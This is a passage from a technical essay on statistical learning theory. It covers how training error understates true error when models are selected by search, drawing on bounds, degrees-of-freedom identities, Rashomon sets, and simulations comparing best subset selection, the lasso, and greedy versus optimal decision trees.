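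They also write that four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse, which is a little optimistic. Their formula gives that result only if the better classifier makes no mistakes that the other avoids. Even then, the chance of four disagreements all going the same way is one in 16, or 6.25%, though five would be enough.

The test based on these disagreements is McNemar's test. Dietterich, in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, compared five tests and found that only McNemar's had an acceptable rate of false alarms for algorithms that can be run only once. For algorithms that can be run ten times, he recommends repeated two-fold cross-validation, partly because it measures how much the result depends on the choice of training set. McNemar's test can't measure that because it compares two finished models.

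The formula and the test work as described on held-out cases, and on any data when comparing two previously published scores. They are not valid on the data used to fit the models, because fitting makes the free model look better on exactly the cases where the two models disagree.

### Two models fitted to the same cases

When the models were chosen on the same data, the analyst can apply a union bound to the paired differences. Bernstein's inequality suits this better than Hoeffding's because its margin is smaller when the variance is small, as it is when two models rarely disagree. Hoeffding's inequality gives every comparison the same margin, whether the models disagree on 1% of cases or 50%. The true variance is unknown, but *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) proves a version that uses the sample variance instead.

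Their theorem is for losses between 0 and 1. A paired difference runs from −1 to 1, which doubles the last term. Let $M$ be the number of ways to pair a constrained model with a free one, and let $V$ be the sample variance of the case-by-case difference, roughly $q - D^2$ as measured on the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair satisfies

$$|\text{true cost} - \text{training cost}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(4M/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{14\ln(4M/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

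The pair that the two searches return is one of the $M$ pairs, so the bound holds for it too.

The last term is a weakness when data are scarce. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, give a sharper bound for quantities that take only three values, as a paired difference does. They separate the difference into two yes/no quantities, "only the constrained model is wrong" and "only the free model is wrong", because a very tight inequality exists for yes/no quantities. They bound the first share from above and the second from below, then subtract. In their simulations with 100 cases, the empirical Bernstein bound was looser than the alternatives over most of the range, and the split version was close to the best.

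The table applies these results to a limit of four features instead of five, using the same point values as before. It assumes that the constrained score alone is wrong on 3% of the training cases and the free score alone on 2%, so the constrained score's training error is one percentage point higher. Each entry is the margin of error, in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

| | Census, 32,561 cases | Mammography, 961 cases |
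|---|---|---|
| Both scores fixed in advance | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Finite-class bound on each score | 4.5 | 24.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein, all pairs | 2.2 | 31.7 |
| Split bound, all pairs | 1.9 | 10.9 |

On the census data, pairing cuts the margin by more than half. On the mammography data, the empirical Bernstein bound is worse than applying the finite-class bound twice, because its last term alone is 24 points. The split bound is the best of the three in both columns, but none of them can show that a one-point increase in training error carries over to new data. Showing that would take about 108,000 cases with the empirical Bernstein bound and about 667,000 with the finite-class bound.

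The margin also shrinks if the analyst uses the data to choose only one of the models. If the analyst had fixed the four-feature score beforehand and searched only for the five-feature one, the empirical Bernstein margin on the census data would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.5 points.

A similar result holds for infinite classes. A step in a proof in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) compares any model in a class of VC dimension $d$ with the best model in the class. Up to constant factors,

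$$\text{true difference} \lesssim \text{training difference} + \alpha^2 + \alpha\sqrt{q}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{d\ln(n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $q$ is the true share of cases on which the two models disagree. If they never disagreed, only $\alpha^2$ would remain, which shrinks roughly as $1/n$. If they disagree on a fixed share of cases, the last term dominates and shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

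How well a small training difference carries over therefore depends on whether nearly equal models also make nearly the same predictions. The Bernstein condition states this as an assumption about the data source: $q \le B D^{\beta}$ for every model in the class, where $D$ is now how much worse that model is than the best one, $B$ is a constant and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 1$ and $B = 5$, a model one point worse than the best disagrees with it on at most 5% of cases, and a model 0.1 points worse on at most 0.5%. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of the 0.1-point difference is then at most 0.07 points, slightly less than the difference itself. If the two models disagreed on 5% of cases, the standard error would be 0.22 points, more than twice the difference.

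*Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) traces the condition to work by Tsybakov, who showed that it holds in classification when the class contains the best conceivable rule and few cases are almost equally likely to have either label. Bartlett and Mendelson later showed that the condition is enough for fast learning even when the class does not contain that rule. An analyst can't verify the condition from training data, and it fails when two very different models are almost equally good. Wu and Seldin point out that a small average difference doesn't help if the individual differences are mostly $+1$ and $-1$ and cancel out.

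### The luck of the winner

When a search picks the best of many candidates, the winner's score is partly due to luck, as the coin-toss rules showed. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace three known faults of learning algorithms to a failure to adjust for this luck: picking the wrong feature for a split, overfitting, and "oversearching", in which a more thorough search produces a less accurate model.

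The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and on how much their predictions differ. If 20 models all have a true error of 20% and make independent mistakes on 1,000 cases, the best will have a training error of about 17.6%, which is 2.4 points lower by luck. If any two of them instead disagree on only 5% of cases, the best will beat the average of the 20 by about 0.9 points. (Both figures treat the errors as normally distributed.) If only one of these similar models meets a requirement unrelated to accuracy, imposing that requirement will raise training error by an average of 0.9 points and leave true error unchanged.

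That is larger than the 0.7-point standard error for a pair fixed in advance, and it doesn't average out because it always points the same way. An analyst who repeats the comparison on 50 new samples will find an average difference of about 0.9 points and may mistake the consistency for proof.

Jensen and Cohen discuss three remedies: randomization tests, cross-validation and the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni adjustment uses the union bound, so it has the same defect of treating similar models as if they were unrelated.

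Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, reduce this waste. If one model's measured error is close to its true error, a second model that is right and wrong on nearly the same cases can be far off only if, by chance, the few cases where they differ are strongly skewed in one direction. Their version of the union bound adds only the probability of that for the second model. They tested it on 66 image classifiers and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. With this similarity, about four times as many models can be scored on the same images before any error estimate is likely to be off by a percentage point.

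Allowing four times as many models is a small improvement, because the number of models enters the bound only through its logarithm. The standard bound already allowed 257,397 models, so for a fixed number of models the margin narrows by only about 4%. Their main theorem also assumes that nobody used the images to choose the models. Similarity between models reduces how much the model with the lowest training error benefits from luck, as the 20-model example shows, but this bound doesn't measure the size of that reduction.

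Choosing the wrong model from a group of near-equals may do little harm. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had been missing since the 1990s and retested several kinds of classifier on them. One small neural network had an error of 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the recovered digits, but the ranking of the classifiers mostly held, changing only where models had similar errors. Among networks with one hidden layer, the best on the official digits had 700 hidden units and the best on the recovered ones had 1,100. A paired test on the official digits had found no significant difference among networks with 300 to 1,100 units.

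Choosing the best of several constraints tends to understate how much that constraint raises error. If an analyst fits models under 20 different constraints and reports the one that raises training error least, that small increase is probably partly due to luck. On 10,000 held-out cases where two models disagree on 5%, a single comparison needs a difference in error of about 0.37 percentage points to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. With a Bonferroni adjustment for 20 comparisons, it needs about 0.63 points.

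### Empirical and true Rashomon sets

Researchers often call a set of near-equal models a Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions. The empirical set contains every model whose training objective is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best, typically equivalent to one to three points of accuracy. The true set contains every model whose expected objective on new cases is within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected objective.

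A constraint raises the lowest achievable training error by at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when some model in the empirical set meets it. When people say that a constraint adds little error, they usually mean that some model in the true set meets it, but the two sets can be very different. With 1,000 coin-toss rules, 100 cases and a tolerance of three points, the empirical set typically contains about six rules, while the true set contains all 1,000.

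The finite-class bound implies that, with 95% probability, every score in the empirical set has a true error within $\varepsilon$ plus 3.0 points of the best in the class on the census data, and within $\varepsilon$ plus 16.5 points on the mammography data. These figures are smaller than twice the uniform margin because the score with the lowest true error doesn't depend on the sample, so the margin for a single model is enough to bound the gap between its training error and true error.

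Hsu and colleagues prove that the empirical set is stable when some of the data change. If two datasets of $n$ cases differ in at most $K$ of them, every model in the set for one dataset is also in the set for the other once the tolerance rises by $2K/n$. This holds because changing $K$ cases moves any model's error, including the best model's, by at most $K/n$. With 1,000 cases and 10 changes, the tolerance rises by two percentage points. When they changed up to 6% of the cases in four datasets, more than 80% of the models remained in the set.

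They infer that refitting on new data would not radically change the pool of good models. The theorem doesn't support this for a fresh sample, which replaces every case. In that case $K = n$, and the tolerance rises by 200 points.

Another of their theorems covers new data from a source that has shifted. It assumes that the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcome does not. Models within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best on the old source are then within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the new one, as long as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sources, a measure of how different they are, is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$. For a tolerance of two percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.02$), that limit is 0.00005. A change in the share of patients over 75 from 50% to 50.5% would reach it. The theorem also concerns the true set, so an analyst can't tell which models it covers.

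Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call the true set "practically unmeasurable", but they show how knowing something about it would help. If a simple class is part of a larger one, and some simple model has a true error within $\gamma$ of the best in the larger class, then the lowest training error in the simple class is a good estimate of the best true error in the larger class. For the five-feature census scores, the estimate can be too low by about 2.3 points or too high by about $\gamma$ plus 0.7. These margins don't depend on the size of the larger class, so it could contain every linear model with precisely stored coefficients.

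The argument is circular as a way to measure how much a constraint raises true error, because the smallest possible $\gamma$ is that increase. But half of the argument gives analysts a usable test. A certified constrained model has a training error no higher than that of the truly best constrained model, whose training error is unlikely to be far above its true error. So if the certified model's training error is clearly higher than the free model's error on held-out cases, the constraint does raise true error. Overfitting during the search can't produce this result, since it lowers the constrained model's training error.

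The test is strict and will miss small increases in error from the constraint. In the invented example of the two trees, the constrained tree had a training error of 20% and the free tree had a test error of 24%, so the test finds no evidence that the constraint increases error, even though the constrained tree's training error is two points higher than the free tree's.

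## How searching for a model adds optimism, even under tighter constraints

The bounds on the gap between training and true error are often too wide to distinguish models whose errors differ by a point or two. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, statisticians have an exact formula for optimism. It covers procedures that search for a model as well as those that fit a fixed one, and the search can add more optimism than the fitting.

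### The optimism identity

Take $n$ cases whose features are fixed. The outcome of case $i$ is $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its true mean and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independently from case to case. A fitting procedure turns the $n$ outcomes into $n$ fitted values $\hat y_i$. To measure test error, draw a new outcome $y_i^*$ for every case, with the same mean and fresh noise. Adding up the squared errors over all the cases gives

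$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i}(y_i^*-\hat y_i)^2 - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 = 2\sum_{i}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i) = 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}$$

The degrees of freedom, $\mathrm{df}$, are the sum of the covariances between each outcome and its fitted value, divided by $\sigma^2$. All the errors below are also sums over the cases, so dividing them by $n$ gives the error per case.

Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, credit the short proof to the statistician Bradley Efron. The noise in a new outcome is independent of the fitted value, so the expected squared error on it is $\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}(\mu_i-\hat y_i)^2$. The fitted value depends partly on the noise in the training outcome, so the expected squared error on that outcome has an extra term, $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)$. Subtracting the expected training error from the expected test error and summing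 over the cases gives the identity.

The covariance therefore measures how closely each fitted value follows the noise in its own outcome. A procedure that ignores the data has 0 degrees of freedom, and one that returns each outcome unchanged as its fitted value has $n$.

A linear model on $k$ features fixed in advance has exactly $k$ degrees of freedom. Its fitted values are weighted sums of the outcomes, $\hat y_i = \sum_j H_{ij}y_j$, with weights that depend only on the features. Since the outcomes are independent, $\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i) = H_{ii}\sigma^2$, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. Least squares projects the outcomes onto a $k$-dimensional space, and the diagonal of such a projection always sums to $k$. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) works through the simplest case, predicting the average outcome for everyone. Each outcome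 has weight $1/n$ in its own fitted value, so the $n$ diagonal entries sum to 1.

Adding $2\sigma^2 k$ to the training error therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the test error. This simple correction, known as Mallows's $C_p$, requires the $k$ features to be fixed before anyone sees the outcomes.

### The best of ten useless features

Suppose there are ten features, uncorrelated with each other and scaled to the same length. The outcome is normal noise with mean zero, so none of the features is related to it. An analyst fits a one-feature model with each in turn and keeps the model with the lowest training error.

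Let $z_j$ be the fitted coefficient of feature $j$ divided by its standard error. The ten values are independent standard normals, and fitting feature $j$ lowers the total training error by $\sigma^2 z_j^2$, so the search picks the feature with the largest $z_j^2$. Because the outcomes have mean zero, the summed covariance is the expected value of $\sum_i y_i\hat y_i$, which is $\sigma^2$ times the expected largest $z_j^2$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the degrees of freedom, which are the expected maximum of ten squared standard normals, about 3.8. Although the final model has one fitted coefficient, it has more optimism than a model with three features chosen in advance.

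Ye proved in 1998 the general result for this setting, quoted by Tibshirani (2014) in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, that the degrees of freedom of the best $k$ features equal the expected sum of the $k$ largest squared normals. With ten features, the best two have about 6.0 degrees of freedom and the best three about 7.4. Using all ten involves no search and gives exactly 10.

On average, a constraint changes test error by the change in training error plus $2\sigma^2$ times the difference in degrees of freedom (constrained model minus free model). The following compares a model limited to one feature with the free ten-feature model, for 100 cases and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

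| | Training error | Test error | Training error plus 2 per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one of ten | 96.2 | 103.8 | 98.2 |
| All ten | 90.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Effect of the limit | +6.2 | −6.2 | −11.8 |

The limit lowers test error by 6.2 but raises training error by the same amount. Correcting training error by counting coefficients gets the direction of the change right, but the estimated benefit is nearly twice the true one because the correction allows the one-feature model only one degree of freedom. The one-feature model's corrected error of 98.2 also makes it look better than predicting zero for everyone, which has a test error of 100 and is in fact the better choice.

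Mikkelsen and Hansen (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators*, point out that neither $C_p$ nor the related criterion AIC adjusts for choosing among models of equal size. In 1992, Leo Breiman called the uncorrected use of such methods "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

### Search degrees of freedom

Tibshirani gives the name search degrees of freedom to the excess over the number of coefficients, when the procedure fits the selected features by ordinary least squares. He derives it exactly for best subset selection with uncorrelated features. In his version, best subset selection minimizes the squared error plus a fixed charge for every feature used, the same kind of charge that RiskSLIM makes for every item in a score. With uncorrelated features this amounts to keeping feature $j$ whenever $|z_j|$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and

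$$\mathrm{df} = (\text{expected number of features kept}) + t\sum_j\left[\phi(t-m_j)+\phi(t+m_j)\right]$$

where $m_j$ is the true coefficient of feature $j$ in units of its standard error and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The sum is the search part. The densities describe how likely each coefficient is to land right at the threshold, and $t$ is the size of the jump in the fit when a feature at the threshold enters or leaves.

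Mikkelsen and Hansen prove this more generally. For a procedure that selects a model and then fits it, the data space divides into regions, one for each model the search could return. Within a region, the procedure is ordinary least squares, and the fit's sensitivity to the outcomes equals the number of coefficients. At a boundary, the fit jumps from one model to another. These jumps add the remaining degrees of freedom, which can be most of the total even though the data fall on a boundary with probability zero.

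The degrees of freedom added by searching depend on the true signal as well as on the number of candidate models. With 100 features and no signal, they peak at about 48, when the penalty keeps 31.7 features on average, which brings the total to about 80. The number of possible subsets is greatest at 50 features, so the search doesn't add the most degrees of freedom where there are the most candidates.

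Suppose ten of the 100 features have true coefficients eight standard errors from zero. When the penalty is set so that the model keeps ten features on average, the search finds the same ten every time. The search then adds almost nothing to the degrees of freedom, which are about 10. If the penalty is raised until the model keeps only five on average, many subsets fit almost equally well, and the noise determines which five are kept. By the formula, the degrees of freedom rise to about 37.

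### Best subset selection and the lasso

The lasso also drops features, but it penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of the number of features, which shrinks the coefficients it keeps toward zero. For normal noise and a fixed penalty strength, its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of features it keeps. Choosing features with the data adds covariance, shrinking their coefficients removes some, and on average these effects cancel exactly.

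Tibshirani compared the methods in a small simulation with 20 cases and ten features in two correlated groups, redrawing the outcomes 100 times. When best subset selection kept slightly fewer than three features on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom. The lasso used about as many as it kept features. Two three-feature models from the same ten candidates can therefore have very different optimism, and nothing in the finished models reveals it. (Lower optimism doesn't guarantee a lower test error, since shrinkage also raises the lasso's training error.)

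If the analyst uses least squares to refit the features that the lasso selected, shrinkage no longer offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. With uncorrelated features, the refitted model has exactly as many degrees of freedom as best subset selection of the same average size. In the simulation with correlated features, it had fewer than best subset selection but more than the lasso.

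Wang and colleagues extend the idea to models that build new features from the old ones. In their comparison, ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients without dropping any, has fewer degrees of freedom than coefficients. Best subset selection and regression trees have more, and the excess is large for trees. A tree with four leaves has four fitted numbers, but the procedure also used the outcomes to decide where to split. So counting leaves is likely to understate the optimism of the shallow trees that analysts call simple.

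### A constraint that adds optimism

In the ten-feature example, the constrained model had fewer degrees of freedom than the free one, though more than you would expect from its size. In the example with ten strong features, the constrained model had more degrees of freedom than the free one, and Janson and colleagues show why using only two outcomes.

Both outcomes have true mean $A$ and noise with standard deviation 1. A free model fits each outcome with its own coefficient, so it has 2 degrees of freedom. The constrained model can use only one coefficient, so it fits the larger outcome and predicts zero for the smaller.

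The pair of outcomes can be drawn as a point in the plane. The free model can return any point, while the constrained model returns the nearest point on either axis. When $A$ is large, the data form a small cloud around $(A, A)$, which is equally far from both axes. Half the cloud projects to points near $(A, 0)$ and the other half to points near $(0, A)$. A tiny change in the noise can therefore move the fit from one axis to the other, a distance of about $1.4A$.

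Each fitted value is close to $A$ if its own noise is the larger of the two and zero otherwise, so it depends strongly on that noise. For large $A$, this one-coefficient model has about $0.564A + 1$ degrees of freedom, where 0.564 is the expected maximum of two standard normals. That is 6.6 for $A = 10$. For $A = 10{,}000$, Janson and colleagues estimated 5,630 by simulation, with a standard error of 26.

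These figures distort a comparison less than their size might lead one to expect. For $A = 10$, the constraint raises the training error from 0 to about 89.7 and the test error from 4 to 103. The increase in training error is therefore about 9% smaller than the increase in test error, which is 99. For $A = 10{,}000$, it is only about 0.01% smaller, because the error from ignoring an outcome grows with $A^2$ and the optimism only with $A$.

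When the constrained model has the higher optimism, comparing training errors understates how much the constraint raises test error, instead of overstating it as it usually does. The difference still has the right sign on average, because the constraint raises both training error and optimism. Ranking two different constraints by training error is riskier. If neither allows every model the other does, the one with the lower training error may simply have higher optimism.

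Janson and colleagues also looked for the effect in a more ordinary regression, with 50 cases and a strong signal spread over all 15 features. The full model has 15 degrees of freedom, but choosing the best subset of a given size gave more than 15 at several smaller sizes. The same happened with forward stepwise selection, which adds one feature at a time and never searches all subsets. They tried a few random datasets before finding one with a marked effect, so the simulation shows that the effect can occur in plausible data but not how often.

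### What convexity rules out

A set of allowed models is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The two axes together are not convex, since the midpoint of $(A, 0)$ and $(0, A)$ is on neither. Janson and colleagues prove that, under squared error, every closed non-convex constraint has some point with two nearest allowed points, and that if the true means are at that point, the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks. They grow roughly as $1/\sigma$, so the optimism, $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}$, still falls toward zero, but more slowly than for a fixed linear model.

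Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, prove a guarantee in the other direction. If the free model is an ordinary linear regression, the constraint is convex, and the noise is normal, the constrained model never has more degrees of freedom than the free one. The constrained fit is the allowed point nearest to the free regression's fit. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so no fitted value responds more strongly to its own outcome than it did in the free regression.

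Both conditions matter. Kaufman and Rosset drop convexity in an example where the true value is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the constrained model must return either −1 or 1. Averaged over the two outcomes, optimism rises from 0.01 to about 0.08. The training error rises by 0.425 and the true error by 0.495.

They then keep convexity but replace the unconstrained regression with a second constrained model. The looser model can return any point in a disk of radius 1, and the tighter one only points on the disk's horizontal diameter. The outcomes lie on a short horizontal line above the disk, at height 2. Projecting them onto the diameter moves them straight down, so the fit keeps all of their sideways movement. Projecting them onto the disk pulls them toward the center, which cuts the sideways movement at least in half. The tighter model therefore has more optimism, 0.33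 compared with 0.16, even though both sets are convex and the disk contains the diameter.

Tightening the lasso's penalty can also add optimism. In a constructed dataset with 1,001 cases and three features, a penalty of 0.5 gave a higher training error and more degrees of freedom than a penalty of 0.1. Kaufman and Rosset regard this as typical of the lasso in natural examples. They prove that tightening never adds optimism for a family of linear methods that includes ridge regression with a fixed penalty, provided the noise is equally large for all cases. If the analyst caps the size of the coefficients instead, tightening the cap can add optimism, but their example needed unequal noise and an unusual geometry.

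Few of the requirements that people place on scoring systems are convex. The table compares each with free linear regression on the same features.

| Requirement | Convex | Can it add optimism? |
|---|---|---|
| No negative coefficients | Yes | No |
| A cap on the sum of absolute coefficients | Yes | No |
| At most $k$ features | No | Yes |
| Whole-number points | No | Yes |
| One of two features, but not both | No | Yes |

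The midpoint between a score that gives 1 point for age and one that gives 2 is 1.5 points, which a whole-number rule forbids. The midpoint between a model that uses only age and one that uses only weight uses both, which breaks an either-or rule. The last column uses "can" because whether a requirement adds optimism depends on the unknown truth. In the example of ten useless features, limiting how many could be used reduced optimism.

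These results are for squared error. Scoring systems predict yes/no outcomes, whose noise varies with the risk, and analysts judge them by classification errors or logistic loss. Efron extended the optimism formula to other losses. Kaufman and Rosset expect the same general pattern for those losses but leave the details to future work.

### Choosing the size of the model as well

Analysts rarely stop at one limit. They fit models of several sizes, correct each training error, and keep the model with the lowest corrected figure. Even if each correction is unbiased, the lowest figure is again too low on average. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, call this remaining bias excess optimism and prove that it limits the harm from choosing:

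$$\text{error of the chosen procedure} \le \text{error of the best single candidate} + \text{excess optimism}$$

Searching for a model adds optimism because the expected minimum of several unbiased error estimates is never above the smallest of their expected values, which is the true error of the best candidate. This also applies when an analyst chooses by held-out error.

The excess optimism depends on how the candidate models relate to each other. Suppose the analyst ranks the features before seeing the outcomes and considers only the first, the first two, the first three and so on. With no signal, choosing among these models adds fewer than 10 degrees of freedom, no matter how many features are on the list. If there are only two candidates, one feature apart, the choice adds 0.415 with no signal and at most 0.575 with any signal. Choosing among all subsets adds far more. Breiman's rough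 calculation for uncorrelated, useless features gives 0.42 degrees of freedom per feature, or about 42 for a list of 100. A hospital that ranks its checklist items by clinical judgment before looking at the data, and uses the data only to choose the checklist's length, therefore adds much less optimism than one that lets the data choose the items.

Tibshirani and Rosset also prove that the search part of best subset selection is never negative, whatever the correlations among the features, which Tibshirani had only conjectured. Their upper limit on it, 2.29 per feature, does not hold in general. In *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021) found that the derivation leaves out a term that is zero only when there is no signal. Tibshirani's earlier exact formula gives a counterexample. With 100 uncorrelated features, all with true coefficients of eight standard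 errors, and a penalty per feature that keeps 50 on average, the fit has about 370 degrees of freedom, but the limit would allow only 279. A fit using all 100 features has 100 degrees of freedom.

The corrected bound covers any finite set $S$ of candidate subsets. Up to a constant and a further logarithmic factor, the excess degrees of freedom are at most

$$\sqrt{r\,\log|S|} + \log|S|$$

where $r$ is the best candidate's expected squared distance from the true means, divided by $\sigma^2$. The number of candidates enters through its logarithm, as in the finite-class bound. If $r$ grows faster than $\log|S|$, the chosen model's distance from the truth approaches the best candidate's, so the main conclusion of *Excess Optimism* survives. The constant is unspecified, so the bound can't supply a correction for a particular dataset.

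Simulation can estimate the excess degrees of freedom that come from searching. Tibshirani and Rosset generate new outcomes around the fitted values, repeat the whole procedure on each set, and measure the covariance between outcomes and fits. In their tests this estimated the excess reasonably well, but it greatly underestimated the total degrees of freedom when there were as many unknown means as outcomes. It also requires a full refit for every simulated dataset. Ustun and Rudin's solver needed 234 minutes to find the best score on their synthetic data, and at that speed 1,000 refits would take more than five months on one machine.

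### New cases have new features

The identity compares training outcomes with new outcomes for the same cases, as if a hospital's next patients had exactly the same ages and blood pressures as its last ones. True error concerns new patients, whose features are also new. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, show what this changes:

$$\text{optimism for new cases} = \text{optimism for the same cases} + B^{+} + V^{+}$$

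$B^{+}$ and $V^{+}$ are the extra bias and extra variance of predictions at features the procedure has not seen. For least squares on a fixed set of features, both are provably nonnegative, so the usual optimism estimate of $2\sigma^2 k/n$ per case is either too low or exactly right. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the features, which again excludes most yes/no outcomes.

The shortfall depends mainly on the number of features relative to the number of cases. If the features are normally distributed with mean zero and the linear model is correct, $B^{+}$ is zero and $V^{+}$ is $\sigma^2 k/(n-k-1) - \sigma^2 k/n$. With ten features and 20 cases, the optimism per case is $1.0\sigma^2$ for the same cases and $1.6\sigma^2$ for new ones. With 14 features and 961 cases, as in the mammography data, the two differ by less than 1%.

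A wrong linear model adds to the problem through $B^{+}$. A straight line fitted to a curved relation adapts to the part of the curve where the training cases lie, so it does worse on new cases that fall elsewhere.

For other procedures the extra terms can have the opposite sign. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that $V^{+}$ is negative for ridge regression with a heavy penalty, so the error on new cases can be lower than on the old ones. A comparison by degrees of freedom can therefore understate how much less optimistic the training error is for a heavily penalized model than for a free least-squares model, especially when there are few cases.

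## What simulations and added noise show

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the rule that generates the outcomes and can therefore compute a fitted model's true error, which is impossible with real data. The researcher can also increase the noise until training error ranks the models wrongly.

### Choosing features in linear models

Best subset selection has the lowest training error of any linear model with the same number of features. Forward stepwise selection and the lasso can at best tie with it. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, tested whether this order survives on new data. (They published a revised version in 2020 as *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?*)

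The simulations generated outcomes from linear models in which only a few features mattered, and varied the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true means divided by the variance of the noise. A perfect model explains SNR/(1 + SNR) of the variance in the outcomes, or 50% at an SNR of 1. The simulations covered ten SNRs from 0.05 to 6, and results were averaged over ten runs of each setting. Each method's number of features or penalty was chosen on a separate validation set as large as the training set.

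| Training cases | Candidate features | Features that matter | SNR at which best subset overtook the lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | About 1.22 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | About 0.42 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | Often not by 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Often not by 6 |

The figures of 1.22 and 0.42 come from runs in which neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.35 and the relevant features had equal coefficients. A rough calculation from those settings suggests why the order changes at those values. Near the crossover, each relevant coefficient lies three to four standard errors from zero, so a search finds most of the right features. With 100 cases and an SNR of 0.25, each lies only about one and a half from zero, so noise determines many of the search's choices, and the search adds optimism that the lasso's shrinkage would have offset.

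Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, describe the extreme case, in which, as in the example of ten useless features, nothing predicts the outcome. For any least-squares fit,

$$\sum_i y_i^2 = \sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \sum_i \hat y_i^2$$

The sum of $(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$ is the training error. Since the true mean of every outcome is zero, the sum of $\hat y_i^2$ is the model's squared distance from the truth. These two sums add up to a fixed total, so any reduction in training error raises the error on new outcomes by the same amount. Best subset selection minimizes training error, so it returns the worst predictor of all the least-squares models within its size limit.

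They also ran a simulation with 40 cases and 60 features, five of which affected the outcome. Ridge regression and the lasso predicted better than best subset selection at low SNR, and best subset selection predicted better at high SNR. Adding a shrinkage penalty to best subset selection recovered most of the lost accuracy at low SNR. Because the penalty raises training error, a comparison of training errors would have made it look purely harmful.

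Throughout the simulations by Hastie and colleagues, forward stepwise selection did about as well on new data as best subset selection. Best subset selection's exhaustive search lowered training error, but most of that gain did not carry over. The search was often incomplete, because they stopped the solver after three minutes for each subset size. With 500 cases and 100 features, it proved that an average of 17.55 of the 50 subsets it returned were optimal, and with 1,000 features only 1.61. With ten features, though, the solver needed about 3.4 seconds for all the subset sizes together, so the time limit can't explain why best subset selection had no clear advantage there.

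The relaxed lasso, which blends the lasso's coefficients with a least-squares refit on the same features, was the most accurate method overall. The blend was tuned on validation data, so the method could shrink the coefficients heavily when the noise was high and hardly at all when the signal was strong.

More recent simulations show the same pattern. In *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025), the lasso and relaxed lasso do best at low SNR, while best subset and stepwise selection improve as SNR rises. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) finds that ridge regression is best at low SNR. In its runs with 75 cases and either 75 or 150 features, best subset selection performed best only at very high SNR.

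### Greedy and optimal trees on simulated data

*Optimal Hypersurface Decision Trees* (He, 2025) draws partly on simulations to reject the claim that optimal decision trees overfit more than greedy ones. Critics often make this claim on the grounds that a thorough search finds more chance patterns.

He generated the labels from random trees with two to four splits. Each split compares a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff, which with two features draws a slanted line, and each leaf has its own label. Every setting uses 50 random trees, and the test labels contain no noise. The most direct comparison is between CART, the standard greedy method, and ConTree, an exact solver that finds the tree with the fewest training mistakes. He limited both to a depth of two, and both split on one feature at a time. These are the accuracies, in percent, without label noise and with a true tree of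 two splits:

| Features, training cases | Greedy: training, test | Optimal: training, test | Optimal tree's lead: training, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, 100 cases | 89.8, 75.5 | 93.5, 78.6 | 3.8, 3.2 |
| 2 features, 200 cases | 89.0, 84.6 | 92.9, 88.5 | 3.9, 3.9 |
| 2 features, 1,600 cases | 85.7, 85.0 | 90.1, 89.4 | 4.5, 4.4 |
| 4 features, 100 or 200 cases | 79.9, 74.0 | 82.8, 76.2 | 2.9, 2.2 |
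| 8 features, 100 or 200 cases | 75.1, 67.5 | 77.8, 69.4 | 2.7, 1.9 |
| 12 features, 100 or 200 cases | 70.4, 62.8 | 73.4, 63.5 | 3.0, 0.8 |

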